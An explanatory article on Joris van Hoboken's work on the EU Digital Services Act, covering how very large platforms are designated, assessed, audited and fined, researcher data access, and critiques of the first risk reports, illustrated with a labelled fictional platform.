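# Joris van Hoboken on the Digital Services Act: risk assessments, audits, researcher access and enforcement

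## Van Hoboken's work and what the DSA requires of very large platforms

Joris van Hoboken (born 1978) is Professor of Information Law at the University of Amsterdam and the founding director of its DSA Observatory, a research hub on European platform regulation. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's 2022 regulation on the duties of online intermediaries, including social media, marketplaces and search engines. Van Hoboken has degrees in theoretical mathematics and in law, and received his doctorate in Amsterdam in March 2012. His thesis, listed as *Search engine freedom* in the University of Amsterdam's *prof. mr. dr. J.V.J. van Hoboken, 1978*, examined what the right to freedom of expression implies for how the law governs web search engines. He was a postdoctoral fellow at New York University from 2013 to 2016. He later held a part-time chair in fundamental rights and digital transformation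 at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) until September 2022, and remained a part-time professor in Brussels until 2024. He has held his present Amsterdam chair, which emphasizes law and digital infrastructure, since March 2024.

VUB's *Joris Van Hoboken* and the University of Amsterdam's *Prof. J.V.J. (Joris) van Hoboken* both disclose that Microsoft supported the Brussels chair. Microsoft runs Bing, which falls under the DSA's strictest rules, and he still held the chair while the EU was negotiating the law. The Observatory started in January 2021 with money from the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network George Soros founded. According to the DSA Observatory, it also belongs to a wider research initiative funded by the Dutch education ministry. Van Hoboken sat on the board of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation that has since taken Meta to court under the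 DSA, from 2007 to 2017. In October and November 2026, he and his colleague Paddy Leerssen were engaged as consultants to train the Dutch regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), in the DSA.

### Designation, risk assessment and mitigation

Many of the DSA's duties apply to all online platforms except those run by the smallest firms. Articles 33 to 43 add further duties for very large platforms (Council of the European Union, 2022). These are online platforms or search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Companies report their own user numbers, but the Commission can use other information if they fail to. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. The Commission must withdraw the designation if the service stays below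 the threshold for a full year.

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission had 28 services on its list, including YouTube, Amazon, Wikipedia and Zalando. The latest additions are Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which the Commission classed as a search engine. It designated all three on 31 August 2026, and they must comply by January 2027, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

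To illustrate the procedure, suppose a fictional video platform, Vidlane, has 80 million monthly users in the EU, its European head office in Dublin and a worldwide turnover of €50 billion. Its engineers retune the recommender, the system that picks the next video, to favour clips that people watch to the end. Among users aged 13 to 17, the share of recommended clips that show or encourage self-harm rises from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000.

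Vidlane has to discover this itself. Under Article 34 a very large platform must carry out a risk assessment at least once a year, at its own cost, to identify the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. Systemic risks are large-scale harms under four headings:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including the rights of the child;
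- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Much self-harm content is lawful, so Vidlane's problem belongs mainly under the last heading, together with the rights of the child. The company must examine how its recommender, content moderation, terms of service, advertising systems and data practices influence each risk, and weigh how severe and probable the harm is. But Article 34 prescribes no metric, so Vidlane decides whether to break down exposure by age group, which is the only way the increase would show up.

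Platforms also have some discretion over when they assess risks. A platform must do so before it launches a function that is "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks, but the company first decides whether a function meets that test. If Vidlane's managers treat the change as routine tuning, they can wait until the next yearly assessment to examine it. Once the assessment is complete, Vidlane must send a report on the results to the Commission and the Irish regulator without undue delay, but the public sees the report later. Vidlane must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years and provide them if either authority asks.

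Once Vidlane has identified the risk, Article 35 requires it to mitigate that risk through changes to design, moderation or recommendation. These measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and the company must consider their impact on fundamental rights. The article lists eleven kinds of measure, including testing and adapting algorithms, age verification and parental controls, and lets the company choose among them. Vidlane could return to the old ranking for minors, filter self-harm clips out of recommendations, or switch off autoplay for accounts under 18. A crude filter would also exclude videos by people who describe their recovery, and the company has to take such effects on free expression into account. The Commission may issue guidelines on particular risks.

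Two further duties apply whatever the assessment finds. Article 38 requires a very large platform to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user, so a 15-year-old on Vidlane could switch to, say, a chronological feed. Article 41 requires a compliance department, separate from the business side, whose head reports directly to the company's management body. That body must review and approve the company's risk policies at least once a year, so Vidlane's directors would find it hard to claim later that the recommender was solely the engineers' responsibility.

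### The audit and the published reports

Article 37 requires an independent firm to audit the platform's work at least once a year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, so the article sets conditions to limit the conflict of interest. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the twelve months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the twelve months after. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) later added more detailed rules on how auditors should work.

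The audit covers all the due diligence duties in the DSA's third chapter, not just those on risk, and any codes of conduct the platform has joined. For each, the auditor gives one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Suppose Vidlane's auditor finds that nobody tested the new ranking on minors, and gives a "positive with comments" on Article 34 with a recommendation to test every major change by age group within six months. Vidlane then has one month to adopt a report on how it will do this. The auditor cannot compel Vidlane to follow the recommendation, but if Vidlane declines, it must explain why and describe what it has done instead.

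The public sees nothing until after the audit. Article 42 gives the platform three months from receiving the audit report to publish it, along with the results of the risk assessment, the mitigation measures and its own response to the audit. Because the yearly audit comes first, an assessment can be more than a year old by the time outsiders read it. The published version may also be shortened, because the platform can remove material that it considers confidential, or that would weaken its security, undermine public security or harm users. Vidlane might well argue that the figures on how its ranking works are a trade secret. The Commission and the regulator in the platform's home country receive the complete reports, with the reasons for each deletion.

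### Two routes to platform data

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to obtain data, so they need not depend on what the platform decides to publish. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe both on behalf of the Commission's research service.

Only vetted researchers can access non-public data. The Digital Services Coordinator, each member state's regulator for the DSA, approves a researcher for one specific project. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and need it for the project, and promise to make their results available free of charge. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules for this kind of access came into force.

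A psychologist in Utrecht who wants to know what Vidlane recommended to teenagers before and after the change could apply to the Dutch coordinator, which would make an initial assessment and pass the file to Dublin. The Irish coordinator decides, because Vidlane's European head office is in Ireland. It has 80 working days, about four months, to send Vidlane a formal request or tell the psychologist why it will not, and can extend that period if it gives reasons.

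Vidlane then has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it does not have the data or if access would create significant vulnerabilities for its security or its confidential information. In either case it must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides within another 15 days. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, commercial considerations may change how access is given but do not automatically justify a refusal. The psychologist will probably have to analyse Vidlane's viewing logs in a secure environment, without taking the data away. Platforms should also publish catalogues of the data they hold, because outsiders cannot easily request a log they do not know exists.

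Access to public data under Article 40(12) does not need a regulator's approval. Researchers ask the platform directly for data that is already visible on its pages, and the platform must provide it without undue delay, in real time where technically possible. Staff of non-profit organisations qualify even if they have no link to a research institution, though the conditions on commercial independence, funding, data protection and necessity still apply. A children's charity could use this route to count self-harm clips on Vidlane and track their view counts. It could not learn what the recommender showed to 14-year-olds, because no public page displays that. If Vidlane refused, the charity could complain to a coordinator or to the Commission, but the Commission gives no opinion on individual cases and uses complaints to look for a pattern of infringement.

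### Who supervises, and what a breach can cost

The member state where a company has its main establishment generally enforces the DSA against it, but Article 56 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the extra duties that Articles 33 to 43 place on very large platforms. The Irish coordinator therefore cannot fine Vidlane for a poor risk assessment. Both regulators can enforce the remaining duties, though the national regulator may act only as long as the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same infringement. These duties include Article 28, which requires any platform accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The Irish coordinator could therefore pursue Vidlane over the self-harm clips under Article 28 until the Commission opened its own proceedings.

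The national coordinators keep some influence over the rest. They can ask the Commission to investigate, and they sit on the European Board for Digital Services, an advisory body that the Commission chairs without a vote. Their power over vetted researchers' access to data matters more in practice, but it is very unevenly spread. According to the Commission's November 2026 list, Ireland is the home regulator for 17 of the 28 designated services and the Netherlands for six. Ireland's authority therefore decides on access to the internal data of Google, Meta, TikTok, X and OpenAI.

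In Vidlane's case, the Commission could start by requesting documents, interviewing staff or inspecting the Dublin office. It could order the company to explain the recommender and open its databases. If it suspected a breach, it would open formal proceedings. Before any decision against Vidlane, it would have to send the company preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply. Vidlane could try to end the case by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. If users face an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures while the case continues.

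In a similar real case, the law firm Loyens & Loeff reports, the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok on 6 February 2026 over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. The Commission provisionally found that TikTok had neither properly identified the risks of this addictive design nor taken proportionate measures against them. TikTok rejected the findings as entirely without merit.

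The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year for an intentional or negligent breach. It first used this power against X in December 2025. Vidlane, with a turnover of €50 billion, could be fined up to €3 billion, depending on the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of the infringement. For misleading answers to the Commission's questions, there is a separate maximum of 1%, or €500 million for Vidlane. If Vidlane then ignored the decision, the Commission could add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, about €6.8 million for each day of delay.

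Even after a fine, Vidlane would have to submit an action plan, including a new independent audit of whether it had carried out the plan's other measures. The Board would have a month to comment, and the Commission another month to decide whether the plan was good enough. Vidlane could challenge the decision before the EU courts, which can also change the amount of the fine.

The Commission also charges each company a yearly fee to cover the costs of this supervision, capped at 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income. Vidlane would owe at most €5 million for a year in which its net income was €10 billion. Public access to the Commission's decisions is incomplete. The December 2023 decision designating Pornhub is still listed as "not yet available".

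### Article numbers in the 2020 proposal and the final law

Van Hoboken's earliest texts on the DSA, from 2021, discuss the Commission's proposal of December 2020, whose articles were numbered differently from those in the final Act. They include *The DSA Proposal's Impact on Digital Dominance*, an essay with Ilaria Buri. In the same year, he warned that risk assessments could strengthen dominant platforms.

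| Subject | 2020 proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and conditions, and respect for users' rights in applying them | Article 12 | Article 14 |
| Risk assessment | Article 26 | Article 34 |
| Mitigation measures | Article 27 | Article 35 |
| Independent audit | Article 28 | Article 37 |
| Data access for regulators and researchers | Article 31 | Article 40 |

The wording changed along with the numbers. The proposal covered only "significant" systemic risks and did not require platforms to assess them before launching a new function. It required auditors to be independent but did not bar them from selling the same client other services. Only researchers at academic institutions could apply for data, and there was no separate route to public data. The national coordinator in a platform's home country, rather than the Commission, would have designated it as very large. Some objections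 from 2021 therefore concern provisions that the EU rewrote before adopting the law.

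## The 2021 warning that risk assessments could strengthen dominant platforms

In August 2021, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the DSA, Buri and van Hoboken (2021) asked in *The DSA Proposal's Impact on Digital Dominance* whether the law might entrench the companies it was meant to restrain. They took Facebook's calls for more regulation as a reason for suspicion. They focused on the power of a few companies to decide what people may say online, and left general questions of monopoly to competition law and the Digital Markets Act, a parallel proposal on competition in digital markets.

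### The argument of the essay

The essay begins with compliance costs. In its impact assessment for the proposal, the Commission predicted that a single set of rules would particularly help smaller companies, which struggle to pay to comply with many national laws. It estimated that a medium-sized company would save about €400,000 a year if it operated in three member states and €4 million if it operated in ten.

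Buri and van Hoboken agreed that harmonisation would help small companies, but they distrusted the Commission's estimates of compliance costs. These costs depend heavily on how many notices (reports of illegal content) a service receives. The Commission had left out the cost of out-of-court dispute settlement. Its tables counted only the cost of handling notices, and it was unclear whether this included moderating content that is lawful but harmful or unwanted.

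They also thought the estimate overlooked that the economics of moderation favour large services. An international service needs staff who know each country's language, politics and culture. It needs someone who reads Estonian whether it receives 50 Estonian notices a month or 50,000, so the cost per notice falls as the service grows. Automated detection also has more potential on the busiest services. They considered the extra costs that the Commission foresaw for very large platforms marginal relative to those companies' turnover.

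The argument about cost is reasonable for the DSA's general duties, such as handling notices and complaints. It does not apply to risk assessments, because only very large platforms have to conduct them and smaller rivals pay nothing. If the assessments strengthen dominant platforms, they must do so in some way other than by raising rivals' costs.

Buri and van Hoboken argued that risk assessments would give platforms more authority over speech, because each platform would itself have to weigh its users' fundamental rights against other aims, such as reducing disinformation. They saw this as part of a wider pattern in the proposal, under which private companies make the first decision about speech and the threat of fines encourages them to remove too much. Only the Commission and the Board would have any leverage over the assessments, chiefly by recommending best practices. This guidance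 would give a platform "an additional line of defense" when it imposed its own standards on users.

Suppose the Board recommends filters for self-harm content, and the filter on the fictional platform Vidlane removes a video in which a woman describes her recovery. When she complains, Vidlane can reply that it assessed the risk, considered her freedom of expression and adopted a measure that regulators recommend, even though she had no part in any of these decisions. Buri and van Hoboken feared that dominant platforms and regulators could similarly settle between themselves what the rules mean across the whole framework, at the expense of users.

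### What the final law adopted

They proposed that the law state more clearly what the assessments are about. They also proposed that fundamental rights bind very large platforms directly in their dealings with users, with stricter standards for dominant services, and that the EU restrict business models that rely on pervasive tracking and on algorithms that maximise attention.

The EU widened the assessments instead of narrowing them. Griffin (2025) points out in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* that the Act never defines "systemic". The Act partly meets the essay's demands on fundamental rights. Article 14 now names freedom of expression and media pluralism among the rights a company must take into account when it enforces its terms. But the standard is the same for a dominant platform as for a small one, and it remains unclear how far users can rely on the EU's Charter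 of Fundamental Rights against a private company.

The law went further on advertising. Platforms may not show profiling-based advertisements to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, or use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, to target advertisements at anyone. No article prohibits algorithms that maximise attention. Platforms must offer an option without profiling, but any other limit on these algorithms depends on what platforms admit in their risk assessments and how regulators respond.

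### What the platforms disclosed

Nineteen services published their first assessments in late 2024. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), this was an important step towards transparency, but the reports mostly treated risk as coming from what users post. Snap, for instance, spent seven pages on physical and mental well-being without considering how Snapchat's disappearing messages, its map or its recommendations of adults as contacts for minors might contribute to the risks.

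The reports were particularly weak on whether countermeasures work. YouTube discussed how its design could contribute to behavioural addiction in children and cited screen-time limits as a response, but did not say whether the limits reduce the risk. TikTok cited a similar tool, which lets minors and their parents cap daily use, but neither its assessment nor the audit considered how effective the tool was. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, documents from litigation in the United States show that TikTok's own teams expected time-management tools to do little about problematic use by minors, which the published assessment did not mention.

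Companies mostly reported on content moderation by publishing scores. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) compared how social media companies rated each risk before and after their own countermeasures. Facebook put child sexual abuse material at tier 5, hate speech at tier 4 and intellectual property infringement at tier 2, where a higher tier means a greater risk. After countermeasures, it rated all three at tier 2. The drop from 5 to 2 is Meta's own assessment of its moderation, and the reports contain so few metrics that outsiders have little means of checking it. Outsiders also cannot easily compare companies, because Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and TikTok and X on five, while Google used no scale.

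A second set of reports appeared in November 2025. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a review by two European civil society organisations, examined what seven services wrote about elections and civic discourse, and found no substantive progress. It rated the reports from "very weak" to "very strong", with "limited" as the midpoint. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Facebook and Instagram | Google Search and YouTube | LinkedIn |
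|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of risks from the platform's own design | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| Breadth of the civic risks considered | Weak | Limited | Weak |
| Whether outsiders can assess the countermeasures | Very weak | Weak | Weak |
| Openness about internal teams and consultation | Weak | Limited | Limited |

LinkedIn considered whether its design could worsen harm, but largely concluded that its professional character reduces the risk. The reports for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although political influencers and young users matter far more on Instagram. TikTok described its recommender more clearly than before and acknowledged that the system can amplify content rapidly, but disclosed no negative findings.

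Liberties and EPD campaign for more disclosure, so their ratings are likely to be somewhat harsh. But their central complaint is factual. The companies published no baseline figures, no amplification rates for political content and no comparison with alternative measures. They also tended to blame "bad actors" for the risks. As Watolla observes, X wrote in its 2024 report that such people "may stay a step ahead".

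All this strongly supports the essay's premise that platforms would define the risks for themselves. Buri and van Hoboken expected platforms to balance speech against harm in their own favour, but did not foresee that the published reports would barely show any balancing. Liberties and EPD found that companies in the first round largely overlooked the removal of too much political content and "shadow banning" (hiding posts without telling the author), the harms to users that most concerned Buri and van Hoboken.

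### The Board's reports and the missing guidance

Article 35 requires the Board to publish a yearly report on the most prominent systemic risks and best practices for mitigating them. The first appeared on 18 November 2025. According to Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, the report referred repeatedly to the power of recommender systems and noted that AI in content moderation can be both a risk and a remedy. It also warned that companies may damage free expression by moderating too much. But it mostly summarised what platforms and outside groups had said, and regulators still relied on the companies to flag problems.

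The Board's report named no best practices. Watolla, in a critique dated April 2026 and released that July, objects that the Board listed countermeasures without asking whether they were reasonable, proportionate or effective, the standard set by Article 35. Readers also cannot trace particular claims to particular sources, or tell which risks are more common on which services. These criticisms are fair, but Watolla's claim that the Board covered only harms that had already happened and ignored foreseeable ones is less convincing. The sentence quoted in support, that the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", suggests the opposite.

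The second report, by the European Board for Digital Services (2026), came out on 1 July 2026 and drew on assessments from 25 services. It sorts countermeasures by type of service and states that business models built on maximising engagement may lead companies to make design choices that aggravate the risks. It again does not call any practice "best" or even "good", and states that nothing in it is guidance on compliance. The Board promises to identify best practices in future editions.

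The "line of defense" that the essay predicted remains largely untested because the recommendations it depended on do not exist. Platforms could try it in the few areas where the Commission has issued its own guidance, such as elections and, since July 2025, the protection of minors. The lack of guidance may benefit them just as much. Liberties and EPD warn that companies could interpret the Board's restraint to mean that small procedural refinements are enough.

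### *Amazon v Commission* on what "systemic" means

The EU courts first dealt with the word "systemic" at any length in the General Court's judgment of 19 November 2025, *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission*. Amazon asked the court to annul its store's designation as a very large platform. It argued that a risk is systemic only if it arises within a system, as in banking, where the failure of one institution can bring down others. Online marketplaces do not depend on one another in this way, so in Amazon's view they could not cause systemic risks.

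The court disagreed and dismissed the case. The DSA concerns risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, and a marketplace can cause such risks without any link to other platforms. Palumbo concludes in *What makes a risk “systemic”?* that scale and impact are now the test, and that the comparison with financial regulation no longer holds. According to a reply on the blog EU Law Analysis (2026), this is overstated because the court rejected only Amazon's version of the comparison.

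Palumbo also infers that Article 34's list of systemic risks is complete, partly because the court did not describe it with words like "include". But the English text of the judgment does use "include" to introduce the dissemination of illegal content and the other headings, so the question is still open.

The judgment leaves part of the 2021 essay's criticism unresolved. A test of scale determines which risks count, but not how a platform should weigh a user's speech against them. A German trade association that supported Amazon complained that the duties were vague. The court replied that the association had produced no evidence that this vagueness prevents the duties from protecting consumers. The first court challenge to this vagueness therefore left in place the lack of focus that Buri and van Hoboken criticised.

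Amazon also criticized the Commission's impact assessment, but its objection was the opposite of the essay's. It said that the Commission had underestimated the costs for large platforms. The court held that even if this were true, it would not make the law disproportionate, and noted that Amazon had not estimated the cost of the IT changes it complained about. Amazon also had not shown that publishing details of its advertisements, as the DSA requires, would make its store less attractive to advertisers. The case therefore produced no figures on whether the DSA helps or hurts dominant companies, and the essay's economic premise remains plausible but unproven.

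Palumbo's list of designation cases pending in May 2026 names Xvideos, Stripchat and Pornhub, but no appeal by Amazon.

### Capture or gradual improvement

Griffin, a legal scholar who wrote the article at Sciences Po in Paris, takes the fear of capture further than Buri and van Hoboken did. Griffin treats risk as a political concept, because someone has to decide which harms count, how to measure them and what to do about them. The DSA gives those decisions first to the companies, which have an obvious reason to choose the cheapest options. They can, for example, present the "brand safety" tools that keep advertisers happy as protection for children. In Griffin's view, the problem remains even when compliance staff are sincere, because they work with data and software that their employer built for commercial purposes and may struggle to get engineers' time.

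Giving the assessments a clearer focus, as proposed in 2021, would not solve this problem. Each company assesses only its own service, so nobody has to examine the combined effect of what platforms do. Griffin gives the example of sexual content. Any one platform can justify a strict ban as a way to protect children, but if every major platform has the same ban, adults have nowhere left to post such material, and sex workers and LGBTQIA+ people suffer most. Companies are also unlikely to conclude that their own business models are the risk.

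A more hopeful view is that risk assessments could improve through repetition. Platforms report every year, and auditors, regulators and outside critics respond. The Commission and the Board can turn the best criticisms into guidance, and a platform that ignores the guidance in its next assessment risks a fine. Civil society groups, which platforms used to consult only when they chose to, would gain real influence, and the standard would rise without any public authority dictating what people may say. Griffin's work leaves some room for this view. In *What do we talk about when we talk about risk?*, Griffin (2024) suggested that the system "will only reinforce" corporate and state power. But a year later, in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, Griffin accepted that outsiders can contest a company's definition of risk through the courts or the media, and that companies adapt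 when they expect such criticism.

The hopeful case depends on regulators passing the criticism on. If they do not, company lawyers take charge of risk and advise against any consultation that the law does not strictly require. So far the evidence is closer to this second outcome. The Board has not produced the guidance on which the cycle depends, and in the second round Liberties and EPD found no traceable sign that outside input had changed any countermeasure. Griffin and Mateus Correia de Carvalho, who studied the experience of civil society groups for a report that the DSA Observatory presented in February 2026, also describe obstacles and inequalities that hinder participation. However, only two rounds have been published, and the second came out in the same month as the Board's first report, too early to reflect it.

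Specialists also disagree on the remedy. In *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework*, Jóźwiak reports on a workshop that the Observatory held in March 2025. Participants worried that a single group could capture the definition of systemic risk, and that narrow early interpretations would be hard to undo. One suggestion was to use precise benchmarks for risk assessments while keeping the concept broad for researchers' data requests. Many others preferred a broad reading throughout, which fits poorly with the essay's call for a more precise focus. Jóźwiak does not attribute any of these views to van Hoboken.

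Capture, as the 2021 essay describes it, also requires regulators who go along with the platforms, and the evidence for this is mixed. Griffin notes that Commission officials have said they prefer dialogue and voluntary commitments to formal enforcement, and users cannot see or challenge what the two sides agree informally. But in 2026 the Commission also used the risk rules against the attention-maximising design that the essay wanted the EU to restrict. It issued preliminary findings against TikTok in February and nearly identical ones against Meta over Instagram and Facebook on 10 July, according to PPC Land's *systemic risk*. These findings are not final decisions, but the Commission would have had no reason to issue them if it had simply accepted the platforms' own account of their risks.

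## Audits and researcher access as outside checks, 2022 to 2026

To coincide with the DSA's publication in October 2022, the DSA Observatory and the legal blog Verfassungsblog held an online symposium on how the law would work in practice. The contributions became a book, *Putting the DSA into Practice*. In its foreword, van Hoboken, Quintais and colleagues (2023) asked whether the DSA gives users, researchers and civil society "adequate tools" to help enforce it, particularly to protect fundamental rights. They left the question open but warned, citing the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), that ambitious rules are a "paper tiger" without effective enforcement.

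In the book, Alexandra Geese, a Member of the European Parliament, counted audits and researcher access among the tools that could end the platforms' advantage in information. Martin Husovec, a legal scholar, was more cautious, because such tools need research communities and local organisations that a law can encourage but cannot create. Van Hoboken has said little about either tool since. IViR, his institute in Amsterdam, lists no publication or talk of his between June 2025 and July 2026 with audits or data access in its title, and his panel at the 2026 CPDP privacy conference dealt with digital sovereignty. Most of the evidence comes from other people, some of whom published it on the Observatory's site.

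### Who sets the benchmark in an audit

Auditors get closer access to a platform than any other outsider, because the platform must open its data and premises to them. The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (December 2025). Holznagel read most of the 19 reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) and used EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube as the main examples, so the detailed criticisms are best supported for EY.

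An auditor needs a standard to measure against, and the DSA uses many open words such as "timely" and "frequently". The Commission's rules require auditors to define their criteria on the basis of information from the platform, including its own benchmarks. Holznagel thinks this can only mean the platform's metrics, not its reading of the law, because an auditor who adopted that reading would be checking the company against its own interpretation. EY came close to doing that in its audit of Facebook. It copied the text of the DSA as its criteria, added Meta's definitions where they existed, and agreed in its contract to offer no legal interpretation.

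The reports at least reveal these definitions. Meta considers its handling of a user's complaint timely if it takes no more than 72 hours. A Facebook user counts as "frequently" posting manifestly illegal content after seven infringements in a year. The first penalty is a 24-hour geographic block, which Holznagel finds surprisingly lenient.

Weak criteria can also hide a possible breach. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed without profiling but did not keep that setting. EY did not mention the problem. Holznagel suspects that EY had never worked out what kind of choice Article 38 requires.

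Results also vary between auditors. A comparison of eight reports on influencer advertising, which the DSA Observatory published in June 2025, found striking inconsistencies in what the firms measured and what they called compliance. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, likens this to financial auditing without any standard procedures or definitions.

The auditors did little testing of their own. EY checked whether Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content by inspecting "a submission" and the confirmation that followed. Holznagel would have preferred an approach like the evaluation of an earlier German law on online hate speech, in which testers sent platforms many notices and observed the response.

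Recommenders received even less scrutiny. EY inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender and confirmed that its main parameters matched those the company discloses. But it expressly gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. On the fictional platform Vidlane, a check like EY's would confirm that the recommender favours clips people watch to the end but miss the threefold rise in self-harm clips among teenagers.

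The Commission's rules require auditors to test algorithms only if they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance. Holznagel argues that researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have already supplied ample grounds for doubt, and that auditors may run tests even without such doubts. This is convincing, because an audit firm that waits for doubts to arise from the platform's own paperwork will rarely have to test anything.

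### Why auditors decline to judge

Besides the three opinions in the DSA, auditors use a "disclaimer of opinion" when they reach no conclusion. Albert, a researcher at the Observatory, compared the opinions on risk assessment and mitigation in all 19 first-round reports. Most were positive or positive with comments, and in the comments auditors usually asked for clearer policies or better documentation. Only X received negative opinions. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers.

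*Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in KPMG's own magazine, Compact, reports that nearly all the first-round audits reached negative conclusions on at least one obligation. Auditors found fault much more readily with duties that are easier to check than with the handling of systemic risks.

The disclaimers follow a position paper by the European Contact Group, a coalition of accounting firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group advises auditors in many cases to give no conclusion on an obligation that the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that another motive is fear of liability if the Commission later reaches a different conclusion. In its Facebook audit, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions because of Commission investigations, including those on minors,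 systemic risks and researchers' access to public data.

Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows this. Confidentiality would justify redacting the published version, but it does not excuse an auditor from doing the work. EY could not blame a lack of cooperation either, since it wrote that Meta had "cooperated fully". The auditors' argument would also make audits least informative about the suspected breaches that matter most.

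Auditors have a better excuse for the disclaimers in the first round. *From regulation to reality*, in KPMG's magazine Compact, points out that the final audit rules appeared only during the first audit year, when platforms had little experience with the controls they needed. KPMG sells these audits and has an interest in defending them. The timing was a real difficulty, but it cannot explain why disclaimers continued in the second round.

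### X's change of auditor

Contrary to the industry's position, X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on X's risk assessment and mitigation even though the Commission had been investigating both since December 2023. According to Albert, X claimed to have assessed the risks of its data practices separately but could not produce the document. X's policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" leaves borderline posts online but limits their spread. FTI objected that X treated this policy purely as a safeguard and had not considered that leaving such posts up could create risks.

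X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. It then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. Among the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. The DSA allows such changes, and regular rotation can protect an auditor's independence. But X's choice shows that a platform can replace a critical auditor with one that, given its published position, is unlikely to give a negative opinion on the same points.

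FTI has since been just as direct with another client, Pornhub. In the third round of reports, Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. An auditor can therefore judge whether a safeguard is adequate if it wants to, but FTI's opinion did not change Pornhub's position.

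The Commission eventually made the judgment about TikTok that KPMG had avoided in the first round of audits. On 6 November 2026, it issued preliminary findings that the company had not properly assessed how its "For You" feed draws users into series of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

The Commission refused a journalist's request for X's first risk assessment and later argued that disclosure could have undermined the audit then under way. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, disagreed, saying that although the DSA links routine publication to the end of the audit, it does not require the Commission to reject every earlier request. She upheld the complaint because the Commission had not examined the document individually, according to Agence Europe's *European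 Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

### Applying for non-public data

Researchers do not depend on the platform for their fees, but they must first obtain access to its data. Under the delegated act of July 2025, a team seeking vetted status must document how it meets the DSA's conditions, with work contracts, a data management plan and an assessment of the privacy risks, and submit everything through the Commission's online portal. A project that compares three platforms needs three applications. Once the coordinator has approved a request and settled any objections from the platform, the team may receive the data as a secure download, query them through an automated interface (an API), or work with them in a secure environment.

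Many difficulties were predictable from the Observatory's workshop of March 2025, which Albert and Leerssen describe in *Workshop Report*. Nearly every researcher who presented a project there asked how to request data without knowing what a platform holds. Some suggested starting with a broad exploratory request and narrowing later ones, as journalists do under freedom of information laws, but this fits poorly with a procedure that requires a precise justification at the outset. Participants also feared having to work in environments run by the platforms, which some had found almost unusable even for public data. They objected that the draft rules let only platforms start formal mediation and let them choose the mediator.

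Catalina Goanta, who had written a chapter for the 2023 book, was among the first to try the procedure. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe their application for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer asked for posts that TikTok's research API did not reliably deliver, and for non-public material such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026 Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, rejected the application on five of seven points:

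- proof that the applicants qualified as vetted researchers;
- independence from commercial interests;
- data security and confidentiality;
- the reasons for requesting these data and this period;
- how the team would publish results while protecting personal data.

The team accepts much of the blame. Its proof of university employment was in a language that the Irish authority does not officially use. It had also assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply, but the Dutch regulator only gave a non-binding opinion, and the decision fell under Irish law. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise universities to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their lawyers, security staff and data protection officers from the start. Their case is little evidence of TikTok's willingness to share data, because the application failed before the Irish authority had to ask the company for anything.

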